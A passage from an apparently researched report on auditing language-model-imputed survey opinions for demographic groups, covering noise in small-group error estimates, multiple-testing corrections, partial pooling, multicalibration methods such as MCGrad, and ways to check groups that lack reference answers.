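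For a group with no signed error and 15% wrong predictions, the 95% confidence interval for the signed error is about ±14 points with 30 people, ±7.6 with 100, ±3.4 with 500 and ±1.5 with 2,500. An evaluation will usually miss a 5-point error in a group of 100, so finding no significant error in a small group is weak evidence that the model represents it well.

When the data are this thin, whether a model counts as fair can depend on where the burden of proof lies. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) compares two rules. The "optimist" rule treats a model as fair until the data show that it isn't, while the "pessimist" rule treats it as unfair until the data show that it performs well enough for every group. Suppose a model has a measured signed error of zero in a group of 50 people, with 15% of its predictions wrong. The interval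 is about 11 points either way. The optimist rule would accept the model. The pessimist rule, with a tolerance of 5 points, would require reference answers from about 230 people.

The optimist's rule can reward an analyst for not collecting more data, because a group of ten is too small to show an error. In experiments by Himmelreich and colleagues, more data generally raised the optimist's score too, but the extra data was also used to train the model. An analyst auditing a finished model still has an incentive to collect less data, since extra reference answers don't improve the model. The pessimist's rule is safer when imputed answers will stand in for people who aren't surveyed, though it may rule out imputation for many small groups.

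Some fairness measures deal with noise by multiplying each group's error by its share of the population. Native Americans were 1.7% of the 2020 respondents, so the model's 13.5-point error for them would become 0.2 points. That figure gives the error's effect on the national total, but it doesn't measure how badly the model represents them. Himmelreich and colleagues object that such weighting lowers the standard for small groups, which are often the ones that fairness measures should protect.

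### Intersections and the shuffling baseline

Combining attributes nearly always increases the worst-group error. When Qi and colleagues divided racial groups by gender, Claude's worst-group error rose from 5.1 to 13.9 points in 2012, from 7.1 to 17.5 in 2016, and from 13.5 to 14.3 in 2020.

Some of this increase would happen even if gender made no difference, because noise alone raises the worst-group error, just as it creates gaps in accuracy. If six equally large groups have no true error and their estimates each have a standard error of 4 points, the worst-group error will average about 6.6 points. Splitting each group in half raises the standard errors to 5.7 points and doubles the number of chances to find a large error. The worst-group error will then average about 11 points, even though the model still has no true error for any group.

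Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that this problem affects all the common summaries of how much a model's performance varies between groups. To correct one of them, the variance, they simply subtract the average squared standard error of the groups' estimates. Resampling the data many times, the usual way to put an interval around such a summary, makes the problem worse because it adds more noise. In their simulations of a model that was equally accurate for 100 groups, the ordinary 95% intervals never contained the true variance of zero, while intervals that allowed for both sources of noise contained it over 99% of the time.

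For worst-group error, shuffling the labels gives a baseline. To test whether dividing racial groups by gender reveals anything new, Qi and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Keep everyone's race, real vote and imputed vote unchanged.
2. Shuffle the gender labels among people of the same race, so that each subgroup keeps its size.
3. Calculate the worst-group error across the shuffled subgroups.
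4. Repeat this 1,000 times, and count how often the result is at least as large as the one from the real labels.

For Claude, this happened in 1% of shuffles in 2012 and 2.5% in 2016, so gender mattered within racial groups in those years. In 2020 it happened in every shuffle. For Llama, only the 2016 result was below 5%.

In the 2020 data, Claude gave the Democrat 12 votes too many among the 89 Native Americans, an error of 13.5 points. Six of these votes were among the 42 women and six among the 47 men, for errors of 14.3 and 12.8 points. No other split between groups of those sizes would make the larger error smaller, which explains why no shuffle could have produced a smaller worst-group error. The test therefore shows nothing about gender within the other racial groups, where large errors may be only slightly smaller than the worst one. Testing each racial group separately would avoid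 this problem.

A positive result on the shuffling test can also come from errors in the broader groups a subgroup belongs to. Claude's largest subgroup error in 2012 was for White men, whose Democratic share it understated by 13.9 points. It also understated that share by 5.1 points for White voters and 8.5 for men, against 2.6 overall. If the errors for race and gender simply add up, we should expect an error of 5.1 + 8.5 − 2.6, or 11 points, for White men, so most of their error needs no explanation specific to them. The shuffling test can't separate this part from the rest, because shuffling removes every effect of gender, including the effect that is the same for all races.

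Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, test for the distinction by fitting two statistical models. In one, the effects of race and gender add up. In the other, each combination can have its own effect. They then check whether the second model fits significantly better. They applied this test to five speech-recognition systems, using 4,282 recordings of 105 people. When they treated every recording as independent, the test found evidence of effects specific to combinations such as Black men. When they averaged each speaker's recordings first, that evidence disappeared. The same mistake is easy to make with imputed surveys, where one person may answer dozens of questions. As with the climate survey described earlier, an analyst should count each person, rather than each answer, as an independent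 observation.

The most convincing intersectional errors in the voter study are those that recur across elections and in both models. The imputed Democratic share was often 15 to 22 points too low for Hispanic men and for Hispanic voters with a high school education or less, and some of these subgroups had over 200 members. Both errors fit the models' general tendency to understate Democratic support among men and less educated people, so they may again be sums of simpler errors, but that doesn't make them any smaller for anyone relying on the imputed answers.

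### Testing many groups at once

When a model represents a group perfectly, a 95% confidence interval for its error still excludes zero 5% of the time. If an analyst tests 20 such groups and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will look misrepresented.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% by the number of tests. For the Native American result, correcting for the 16 groups examined in 2020 widens the interval from 7.5 to 11.4 points either way, still assuming 15% wrong predictions. Correcting for all 92 tests, which cover every group in all three elections and both models, widens it to 13.3 points, and the interval barely excludes zero. The interval for men in 2020 is not close to including zero. If half the respondents were men, it is about 1.4 points either way before correction and 2.5 after correcting for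 all 92 tests.

Bonferroni guards against even one false alarm, at the price of missing real errors. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, argue that a false alarm does less harm than wrongly certifying that a model works well for a group. They instead limit the expected share of false alarms among the groups an audit flags, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

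1. For each of m groups, calculate a p-value, the probability of an error at least as large as the observed one if the true error were zero.
2. Put the p-values in order, from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no more than 0.05 × k / m.
4. Flag the k groups with the smallest p-values.

Suppose five groups have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.2 and 0.6. Their limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure flags three groups. Bonferroni would apply 0.01 to all five and flag only one. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also uses the procedure with rising limits. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) compares how many false alarms and missed problems result from different ways of calculating the p-values.

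In very large groups, by contrast, even small errors can be statistically significant. With 20,000 people and 15% wrong predictions, an error of 0.6 points is significant but would change few decisions. Cherian and Candès therefore test whether a disparity exceeds a chosen tolerance, not just zero. The analyst should set the tolerance before seeing the results, based on how large an error could change the decision.

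### Partial pooling

Partial pooling makes estimates for small groups more stable by combining them with information about other groups. In one version that Herlihy and colleagues describe, each group's estimate moves towards the average:

pooled error = m + w × (e − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here e is the group's measured error, s is its standard error, m is the average error across groups, and τ is the typical spread of the groups' true errors around that average. A precise estimate has a small s, so w is close to 1 and the estimate hardly changes, while a noisy estimate moves a long way toward m.

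If m is 0 and τ is 5 points, the estimate for Native Americans, which has a standard error of about 3.9 points, falls from 13.5 to about 8.5. The estimate for men in 2020 changes only from −10.6 to −10.4.

Herlihy and colleagues tested such methods on hospital records, using a model that predicted which diabetes patients would return within 30 days. They had nearly 74,000 admissions, so they could draw samples of 5,000 and compare each sample's estimates with the true values. They divided the patients by race, age and gender into 32 groups, and nearly half of these had fewer than 25 people in a sample. One group, Hispanic women over 80, had six. Partial pooling gave much more accurate estimates than treating each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer.

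Those gains are averages over many groups. Pooling makes estimates more accurate for small groups whose true error is near the average and less accurate for those whose error is far from it. If the model overstates Native Americans' Democratic support by 13.5 points, the pooled estimate understates that error by 5 points. In the speech-recognition data, pooling lowered the measured error rate for Black men, whom the systems served worst, and raised it for White women, whom they served best. An audit that relies on pooled estimates can therefore understate the differences between groups that it is meant to detect.

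The main method of Herlihy and colleagues is more selective. It combines data from groups that share an attribute, so an estimate for Native American women also draws on data from other women and from Native American men. This works well if a group's error is the sum of an error for race and an error for gender. It would tend to hide errors like the one in the climate survey, where the models seemed to be wrong about Black women because they applied a pattern that held for other women.

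The safest practice is to publish the separate and pooled estimates together, with the number of people in each group. If the two estimates for a small group differ widely, the remedy is to collect more reference answers from its members.

### Who decides which groups count

An evaluation can find errors only in the groups it measures, so whoever chooses the groups can influence the result. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes how someone could add or remove attributes until a model looks fair or unfair.

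They demonstrate this with a model that predicts how much medical care people use, checking it for bias on 134 attributes. One measure showed a racial gap of 12.1 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After a Bonferroni correction for all 134 attributes, the interval ran from −9.3 to 33.4, and the gap was no longer significant. A company could therefore hide a problem either by leaving race out or by testing it alongside 133 other attributes. It could also hide one through its choice of measure, since eight of 12 common fairness measures pointed to a bias against Black people and four to a bias against White people.

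The objection applies to honest evaluations too. If Qi and colleagues had looked only at race, they would have missed the most consistent errors in their data, which concern gender and education. They did not examine religion or region. They also put Asian voters in one category with Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, so any opposite errors for these groups would have cancelled out.

Meding and Hagendorff recommend choosing the attributes and the measure before looking at the data, based on ethical principles and the law, and ideally registering the plan publicly. Researchers who add groups later should label that analysis exploratory. Barocas and colleagues similarly distinguish exploratory evaluations, which suggest where problems may lie, from confirmatory ones, which test a few clear hypotheses with carefully chosen data. They consider most well-known evaluations exploratory. For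 imputed preferences, an analyst could use half of the reference answers to find groups the model may misrepresent, then test those groups on the other half. The correction for multiple tests would then need to cover only those groups.

These replies deal well with manipulation after the fact. An analyst who registers a short plan naming race, gender, age and education can't quietly drop gender or add attributes to weaken the test once the results are in. Publishing every group's error also helps, because readers can then apply their own standard. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) warns that the usual comparisons between pairs of groups can hide important information when there are many subgroups.

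But a registered plan doesn't help groups that nobody thought to include, and it can't list every group. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 combinations of just six attributes that might matter for discrimination in Europe. Divided among that many groups, the 5,141 voters in the 2020 survey would average about two per group. Finding an unlisted group that a model misrepresents requires a method that can search many overlapping groups without making a separate estimate for each one.

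## Calibration within groups and their intersections

Multicalibration is a method that searches thousands of overlapping groups at once, finds the ones for which a model's predictions are wrong on average, and corrects those predictions. It extends calibration, an older standard for judging forecasts.

### Calibrated probabilities and utilities

Predicted probabilities of support are calibrated if each one matches the share of supporters among the people who received it. If a model gives 500 people a 70% chance of supporting a proposal, about 350 of them should support it. Predicted utilities are calibrated if the average outcome among people with the same prediction equals that prediction, according to the definition in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026). If a model predicts that 200 people will each rate a new bus line 6 out of 10, their real ratings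 should average 6.

A model that answers only "yes" or "no" is in effect predicting 100% or 0%, so it can be calibrated only if it is never wrong. Feedback-tuned models that put more than 99% of their probability on one option have almost the same problem. An analyst with some reference answers can fix this by replacing each prediction with the share of "yes" answers observed among people who were given that prediction. If 80% of the people imputed as supporters are supporters, everyone imputed as a supporter gets a prediction of 80%.

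Predictions can be calibrated for the whole population and still be too low for one group and too high for another. In this invented example, the model makes each prediction for 100 rural and 100 urban people.

| Predicted support | Real support, everyone | Real support, rural | Real support, urban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 20% |

Both predictions are right on average for the 200 people who received them, but the model understates rural support by 10 points and overstates urban support by 10 points. A check of overall calibration would miss these errors.

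If a model is calibrated within a group, its signed error for that group is zero, because its predictions are right on average at every level. But zero signed error doesn't imply calibration. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a group in which everyone has a 50% chance of some outcome, while a model predicts 100% for half of them and 0% for the rest. The signed error is zero, but the model predicts a difference between the two halves that doesn't exist.

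### Why calibrated predictions can still be inaccurate

Predicting the group's average for every member is perfectly calibrated for that group, but it hides all disagreement within the group. Suppose support is 90% in one half of a group and 50% in the other. The table compares three sets of predictions. Squared error is the squared difference between a prediction and the real answer (1 for support, 0 for opposition), averaged over everyone.

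| Prediction for each half | Imputed support (really 70%) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 90% and 50% | 70% | 0.17 |
| 80% and 40% | 60% | 0.18 |

Predicting 70% for everyone is calibrated for the group, but it makes the evenly split half look mostly favourable. Predicting 80% for one half and 40% for the other is more accurate for individuals and shows the difference between the halves, but understates the group's support by 10 points.

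*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) explains how this can happen. Squared error is the sum of the calibration error and the variation in real answers among people who received the same prediction. A model can reduce one while increasing the other, so neither accuracy nor calibration is a reliable measure of the other.

Imputed opinions can be less varied than real ones. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents from participants in the European Social Survey. The synthetic respondents' answers varied along about five independent dimensions, compared with nearly ten for the real people.

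Calibrated predictions of average utility can also hide disagreement within a group. If half a group rates a proposal 0 and the other half rates it 10, the average is 5, the same as in a group where everyone is indifferent. A model that predicts 5 for both groups is calibrated, but its predictions don't distinguish the divided group from the indifferent one. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* therefore extends the calibration requirement to predictions of how widely outcomes spread around the average.

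### Why equal error rates are the wrong demand

Many fairness standards require a model to make each kind of mistake equally often in every group. For imputed preferences, this would mean that the average prediction for real supporters is the same in every group, as is the average prediction for real opponents.

Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B support a proposal, and the model is given only each person's group. It predicts 80% for everyone in A and 20% for everyone in B, so the predicted total for each group is exact. But supporters in A get a prediction of 80% while supporters in B get 20%, which violates the standard.

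Hébert-Johnson and colleagues make the same point with weather forecasts. A year ahead, a forecaster gives each of ten winter days an 80% chance of rain in one city and 20% in another. It then rains on eight of those days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's sunny days were given a higher chance of rain than the second city's, and its mayor could complain about this, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny.

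The conflict is general. Let *b* be the real share of supporters in a group, *P* the average prediction for supporters, and *N* the average prediction for opponents. If the group's imputed total is right, then

bP + (1 − b)N = b, and therefore N / (1 − P) = b / (1 − b).

The right-hand side is 4 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so the two groups can't have both the same *P* and the same *N* unless every prediction is perfect (*P* = 1 and *N* = 0). Hébert-Johnson and colleagues recount earlier proofs by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Chouldechova that calibration and equal error rates are incompatible except in such special cases.

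An analyst who equalises the error rates anyway will get at least one group's total wrong. This may be justified when predictions are used to decide something about each person, such as whether to grant a loan, and the aim is to offset past discrimination, but it makes little sense when the aim is to find out what each group wants.

### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

A model that is calibrated within a few large groups can still make errors in the smaller groups inside them. But requiring calibration for every possible group would be too strict. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) point out in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that the people a model got wrong also form a group, and only a perfect model could be calibrated for them.

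Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require calibration only within groups that a fairly simple rule can pick out from the recorded information, before anyone knows the answers. There can still be a huge number of these groups. With 15 yes-or-no attributes, combinations of four define 21,840 groups, such as young religious women who rent their homes, and each person belongs to 1,365 of them.

Given a collection of groups and a tolerance, such as 5 points, they define two standards:

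- **Multiaccuracy:** in every group, the average prediction is within the tolerance of the real average. Their own name for this was "multi-accurate in expectation".
- **Multicalibration:** in every group, the real average at each prediction level is within the tolerance of that prediction. The definition exempts a small fraction of each group, since some levels contain very few people.

Multiaccuracy requires every group's signed error to be close to zero. Multicalibration also rules out errors that cancel between prediction levels. Suppose a model predicts 90% support for half of the women in a survey and 30% for the other half, when the real figures are 70% and 50%. The predicted and real averages for women are both 60%, so the model satisfies multiaccuracy for women. But it exaggerates the gap between the two halves from 20 points to 60, which violates multicalibration.

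### An error that only intersections reveal

Suppose a population consists of four equally large groups, and a model predicts 60% support for everyone. The table shows their real support.

| | Religious | Non-religious | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Old | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| All | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The model is calibrated overall and for young, old, religious and non-religious people taken separately, but it is wrong by 20 points for every combination of age and religion. It understates support among young religious and old non-religious people, and overstates it among young non-religious and old religious people.

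A report that listed errors by age and by religion separately would show zero error for every group. Adding one correction for age and another for religion would not help either, because religion has opposite effects among the young and the old. The climate survey described earlier may show a milder version of this problem, since the models predicted that women were more concerned than men regardless of race.

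The hidden errors can also make the total wrong if the model is used somewhere else. A second town might also be half young and half religious, but with 40% of people young and religious, 40% old and non-religious, and 10% in each of the other two groups. Real support there would be 72%, but the model would still predict 60%. A model that was right for each of the four groups would be right in both towns, as long as people of the same age and religion had the same views in each. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) describes this as a further use of multicalibration, since predictions corrected in one population can adapt to a related one without retraining.

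### How the correction works

The algorithm that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose starts from any set of predictions and repeats one simple correction:

1. Round the predictions to a limited number of levels, such as multiples of 5%.
2. Choose a group and a prediction level, and use reference answers to compare the prediction with the real average among the group's members at that level.
3. If the difference is larger than the tolerance, shift the predictions for all of these people by that difference, keeping them between 0% and 100%.
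4. Repeat until no sufficiently large set of people has an average error above the tolerance.

In the example, the collection of groups would need to include the four combinations of age and religion. The algorithm might start by raising the predictions for young religious people from 60% to 80%. Three more shifts would correct the other groups.

When groups overlap, correcting one can disturb another. Raising the predictions for young people, for instance, also changes the average for religious people. One might worry that the algorithm would go round in circles, but every shift lowers the squared error, so this can't happen. Take a set of people who make up a share *m* of the population, and whose real average is *d* above their prediction *p*. For a person with real answer *y*, the squared error after the shift is

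(y − p − d)² = (y − p)² − 2d(y − p) + d².

Within this set, the average of y − p is *d*. The average change in squared error is therefore −2d² + d², or −d², and across the whole population the error falls by m × d². In the example, each set is a quarter of the population and each shift is 0.2, so each shift reduces the error by 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. Four shifts reduce it from 0.24 to 0.20. The remaining 0.20 is variation within the four groups, which no correction based on age and religion can remove.

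Squared error can't fall below zero, so the number of shifts has a limit. If the algorithm corrects only sets that contain at least 1% of the population and are off by at least 5 points, each shift lowers the error by at least 0.000025. If the error starts at 0.24, the algorithm can make at most 9,600 shifts. Rounding and sampling noise change the exact limit, but the same argument shows that there is one.

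The same calculation shows that fixing group errors need not reduce accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that correcting an existing model in this way raises its squared error by at most a small amount that depends on the tolerance, and that any large change the correction makes to the predictions is an improvement.

Multiaccuracy alone requires much less work. Detommaso and colleagues describe a regression that adds one adjustment for each group a person belongs to and chooses the adjustments that minimise squared error. Each listed group then has zero signed error on the data used for the fit, because otherwise changing its adjustment would reduce the squared error further. An analyst would still have to list the intersections as groups, because in the example the adjustments for young, old, religious and non-religious people would all be zero.

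### Finding the group is itself a learning problem

A computer can check 21,840 groups one at a time, but not every group that can be defined by combining dozens of attributes, because the number of such groups grows too quickly. The alternative is to use a machine-learning model to search for the errors.

For each person with a reference answer, the analyst subtracts the prediction from the real answer. If the predictions are right on average for every group, nothing in the recorded information will help predict these differences. If the predictions tend to be too low for young religious people, a model trained to predict the differences can reveal this, even if nobody listed young religious people as a group. The analyst can then test the finding on reference answers that were not used to train the model.

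Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this connection holds in both directions. An efficient method for weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule somewhat better than chance even if no perfect rule exists, gives an efficient method for multicalibration. Conversely, an efficient method for multicalibration gives one for weak agnostic learning, which computer scientists believe is hard in general. Kearns and colleagues (2018) independently made the same connection for fairness standards such as equal error rates, and called the search for a mistreated group "auditing".

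An audit that finds nothing therefore shows only that a particular learning method found nothing. Many decision-tree programs choose one attribute at a time and keep a split only if it immediately improves the predictions. In the age-and-religion example, splitting by age or religion alone doesn't help, so such a program may stop before it tries the combination. An analyst who has reason to suspect a particular intersection should test it directly.

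### Does multicalibration help in practice?

The proofs assume plenty of data. With a limited sample, the algorithm can treat noise as a group error and change predictions that were right. Researchers have therefore compared multicalibration with simpler methods that apply the same correction to everyone, such as isotonic regression, which adjusts predictions without reversing their order.

Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on five datasets about subjects such as income, mortgages and medical care, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each. They measured the largest calibration error in any group. For simple neural networks, multicalibration generally reduced this error little or not at all, because these models were already fairly well calibrated for every group. The clearest exception was the mortgage data, where this error fell by 0.03 to 0.07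 for several kinds of model.

Badly calibrated models improved more, but isotonic regression often helped them nearly as much. On the medical data, for example, one simple model's largest group error fell from 0.287 to 0.104 with the 2017 algorithm and to 0.122 with isotonic regression.

The results were better for models that process text and images, where multicalibration reduced the largest group error in five of six tests, but it did not always beat isotonic regression, the simpler method. On toxic online comments, the error fell from 0.060 to 0.043 with multicalibration and to 0.032 with isotonic regression. On product reviews, it fell from 0.094 to 0.047 with multicalibration and to 0.078 with isotonic regression.

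*Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) also found that isotonic regression can outperform the alternatives. On census data about laptop ownership, it reduced the multicalibration error from 0.047 to 0.032, more than any of the four other methods tested.

These results make sense if most of the errors were shared. When a model is overconfident about everyone, the same correction for everyone will fix it. But isotonic regression gives the same new value to everyone who had the same prediction, so it can't correct the errors in the age-and-religion example, where all the predictions are 60% and the errors go in opposite directions.

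Studies of imputed opinions have found opposite errors for different groups, such as men and women in the voter study by Qi and colleagues. Such errors don't always require multicalibration. If the model's predictions are too low for men and too high for women, pulling all extreme predictions towards the middle may correct both. Multicalibration is necessary only if men and women with the same prediction give actual answers that differ on average. An analyst can check this by comparing the two groups' answers at each prediction level.

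#### Language-model confidence

Detommaso and colleagues applied multicalibration to a language model's confidence that its own answers are correct. They tested four models on six sets of questions. They grouped questions rather than people, either by clustering similar questions or by asking a language model things like whether a question involved mathematics. The table shows the squared error on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects.

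| Method | Squared error |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.3045 |
| Original multicalibration algorithm | 0.2517 |
| Best correction that ignores groups | 0.2281 |
| Improved multicalibration algorithm | 0.2254 |
| Regression for multiaccuracy | 0.2239 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary calibration, and considering groups added little. The original multicalibration algorithm did worse than a correction that ignored groups, because it overfitted by making many corrections based on few examples each. The improved version corrects larger sets of examples and stops when the error on separate data no longer falls. The regression for multiaccuracy did slightly better still, which is encouraging for analysts with small samples.

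#### Searching without a list of groups

The best results so far come from *MCGrad*, a method developed mainly at Meta (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025). The analyst supplies a list of attributes, such as age and education, but doesn't have to define any groups. MCGrad trains a series of small decision trees to correct the predictions. The trees also use the current prediction as an attribute, so they can find errors affecting, say, older graduates with predictions above 70%. Since each correction changes the predictions, MCGrad repeats the process until the error on separate data stops falling. Stopping after one round more than doubled the multicalibration error on six of 11 datasets.

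Tax and colleagues compared MCGrad with three other methods. Two of these, the 2017 algorithm and a tree-based method called DFMC, corrected errors for a short list of groups. The researchers measured multicalibration error as the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any group. The table shows how much each method reduced this error on average, both for the listed groups and for a much larger collection generated from all the attributes.

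| Method | Listed groups | Large generated collection |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 54% | 56.1% |
| DFMC | 51% | 11.9% |
| 2017 algorithm | 36% | 1.4% |
| Isotonic regression | 16% | 9.6% |

The methods that used the list of groups protected those groups fairly well but did little for anyone else. This supports the worry that auditing only a few familiar groups can leave errors in other groups uncorrected.

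MCGrad reduced the error by 93% on a dataset of 3.2 million people, more than most surveys include, but by only 4% on one of 30,000 and by 2.8% on one of 11,000, where there was little evidence of miscalibration to begin with. In live tests at Meta, it also did significantly better on 24 of 27 models than a standard correction that ignores groups.

### Has anyone applied it to imputed opinions?

Searches of preprints posted since 2025 found no study that multicalibrates imputed opinions across demographic groups. Several studies come close.

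The closest study is *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which concerns language models that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. This is a form of preference imputation, but the study defines groups by features of the answers: which one came first, which was longer, and whether the same family of models wrote it. On five datasets of human preferences, MCGrad typically reduced the errors linked to order by about 64%, to length by 60% and to model family by 46%. It also raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points.

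In that study, the correction used a numerical summary of the answers' text and did not need group labels. But adding the labels reduced the remaining errors, including those linked to order on all five datasets. If this carries over to people, an analyst should give the correction method each person's age, religion and ethnicity directly, instead of relying on it to infer them from a written profile.

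*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) likewise uses groups of prompts and responses, such as medical questions, to calibrate estimates of whether a model's answer is reliable. The mathematics would be the same if the groups were older people or Catholics. These studies can't show whether survey samples are large enough, or whether corrections learned for one opinion question would hold for another.

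*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* calibrates simulated opinions in a simpler way. It compares the pooled simulated answers to each question with a reference distribution and fits one correction per question. This can correct the overall result for a question, but it could leave opposite errors for different groups, such as young and old people.

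*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) used real survey answers to correct the opinion distributions of five models. Averaged over the models, alignment on a 100-point scale rose from 85.1 to 88.4 for people aged 18 to 29, and from 82.7 to 86.0 for those over 65. Both groups gained 3.3 points, so calibration left the gap between them unchanged at 2.4 points.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) represents people's preferences without using demographic groups. It uses a collection of different scoring functions, calibrated to reproduce how much people disagree. One reason to avoid groups is that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. The method may preserve minorities that group averages hide, but by itself it does not show whether those minorities are older, poorer or more religious than others.

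### Where multicalibration can't help

Multicalibration can't correct errors for groups that the data don't identify. If nobody had recorded religion in the age-and-religion example, the prediction of 60% would be calibrated for both age groups, and no algorithm could find the 20-point errors. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an extreme case in which the only recorded attribute is membership in a disadvantaged group. Calibration would then not help distinguish that group's members from one another.

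When an attribute is missing, an analyst can sometimes guess it from other information. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) studies corrections based on such guesses. In its census income data, the guess had an error rate of 4.4% for Black adults and 12.3% for White women. A low error rate can be misleading for a small group. A rule that never assigns anyone to a group containing 5% of people misses every member, but its error rate is only 5%.

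Small groups are also a problem when the attributes are known, because multicalibration requires a separate estimate for every prediction level within every group. A survey of 1,000 people would have 250 in each of the four groups in the example, enough to find a 20-point error easily. If two more yes-or-no attributes divided the sample into 16 equal groups of about 62 people, the margin of error in each group would be 12 points, even if everyone in the group had the same prediction.

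The formal guarantees cover only groups above a chosen minimum size. In the bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove, halving that minimum multiplies the number of reference answers required by about 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45. Adding groups has a much smaller effect, since going from a thousand groups to a million at most doubles the requirement. These are worst-case figures, but they show that searching many groups takes much less data than guaranteeing precise results for small ones. An analyst who will use the predictions for only one decision can choose a weaker guarantee, such as decision calibration, which requires predictions to be right on average only among the people for whom they lead to the same choice.

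Reference answers used for correction are also unavailable for other purposes. Hansen and colleagues found that on the mortgage data, reserving enough data to minimise the largest group error lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points, because less data was left to train the model. This matters less for a language model that is already trained, but the analyst still needs separate reference answers to check whether the correction worked.

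*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) shows that labels with only partial information about the outcome can sometimes correct a model's predictions. But the information still has to come from the group whose predictions need correcting. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* warns that its method may not protect groups missing from the data used for correction. For example, if the survey reached no old non-religious people, it would provide no evidence that the prediction of 60% was too low for them.

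## Checking a group whose true answers are unknown

Every check described so far compares imputed answers with reference answers, but people most want imputation where no reference answers exist. A town that had already asked its older residents about a new clinic, for example, wouldn't need a model to guess their views. Without reference answers, an auditor has to rely on the group's answers to other questions, a small sample of its members, or members' reactions to the answers imputed for them.

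### Testing on questions already asked

The easiest check is to measure the signed error on questions the group has already answered, and assume that the error on the new question will be similar. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argue that this can't rule out systematic error on the new question, however well the model does on the old ones. They cite a comparison with 156 published studies, in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where human participants had shown none, which a researcher who tested only established effects would have missed.

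Even when a model's errors carry over to new questions on average, they may not carry over to a particular question. Suppose its signed error for older people averaged +4 points on 20 earlier questions, with a standard deviation of 7 points. Subtracting 4 points from the model's figure for a new question removes the average error, but the typical error on that question will still be about 7 points. That holds only if the new question resembles the earlier 20.

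A model that fills in answers accurately on topics where the truth is known may do worse on a new topic. Holtdirk and colleagues removed half of the answers to 140 questions from 14 Pew surveys, imputed them, and checked whether the completed data still showed the right relationship between each opinion and political ideology. With gpt-oss-120b, the stronger of their two main models, about nine in ten of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. In the worst survey, only 76% did, and only 50% with the weaker model. The models did worst on surveys about race in America and about gender and leadership. A standard statistical method, which fills each gap with a real answer from a similar respondent, never fell below 86% on any survey. A model that passes a test on science or privacy may therefore fail on subjects like race and gender, where group errors matter most.

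A test can also be too easy if the model has seen the results in training. Using surveys published after the model's training data ends avoids this problem. Holtdirk and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b on German election surveys from 2021 and 2025, of which only the 2025 survey was too recent for the model to have seen. The model's intervals contained the true value 78% of the time in both years, so exposure made no visible difference. But that is a single comparison, and Verasight's digital twins did much better on a frequently polled question than on newer ones.

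Old answers also can't show whether a group has since changed its mind.

An analyst could try to learn a correction from the old questions. Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, trained a small model to predict human answers from several of a language model's answers to the same question. This reduced the error in predicting population averages by up to 58%. The error in predicting individuals' answers fell by up to 71% in an educational test, but by only 27% on OpinionQA's opinion questions. These improvements are averages, so they don't guarantee an improvement for any particular group. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, point out that a correction averaged over several questions or groups is biased if their errors differ even mildly.

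The most informative version of this check leaves out whole topics. To judge how a model will do on housing, an analyst would tune the method without any housing questions and then test it on all of them. If the errors are much larger than on other topics, they may also be much larger on the next new topic.

### Scores that pick the wrong method

An analyst needs a score to choose between imputation methods. Holtdirk and colleagues found that accuracy was a poor guide when they ranked 84 ways of prompting a model. They found a similar problem when they compared ten imputation methods, some of which didn't use a language model. How well the usual scores worked depended on why answers were missing.

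In one test, people's chance of having a missing answer depended on how liberal or conservative they were, which was recorded. Ranking the methods by F1 gave a similar order to ranking them by how well they recovered the true relationship, with a correlation of 0.83. In another test, whether an answer was missing depended on the answer itself, as when opponents of a policy prefer not to discuss it, and the correlation was 0.01. For a score based on the overall shares of each answer, the correlation fell from 0.90 in the first test to 0.08 in the second. One method based on decision trees had nearly the highest F1 in the second test, but its 95% intervals contained the true value only 73% of the time.

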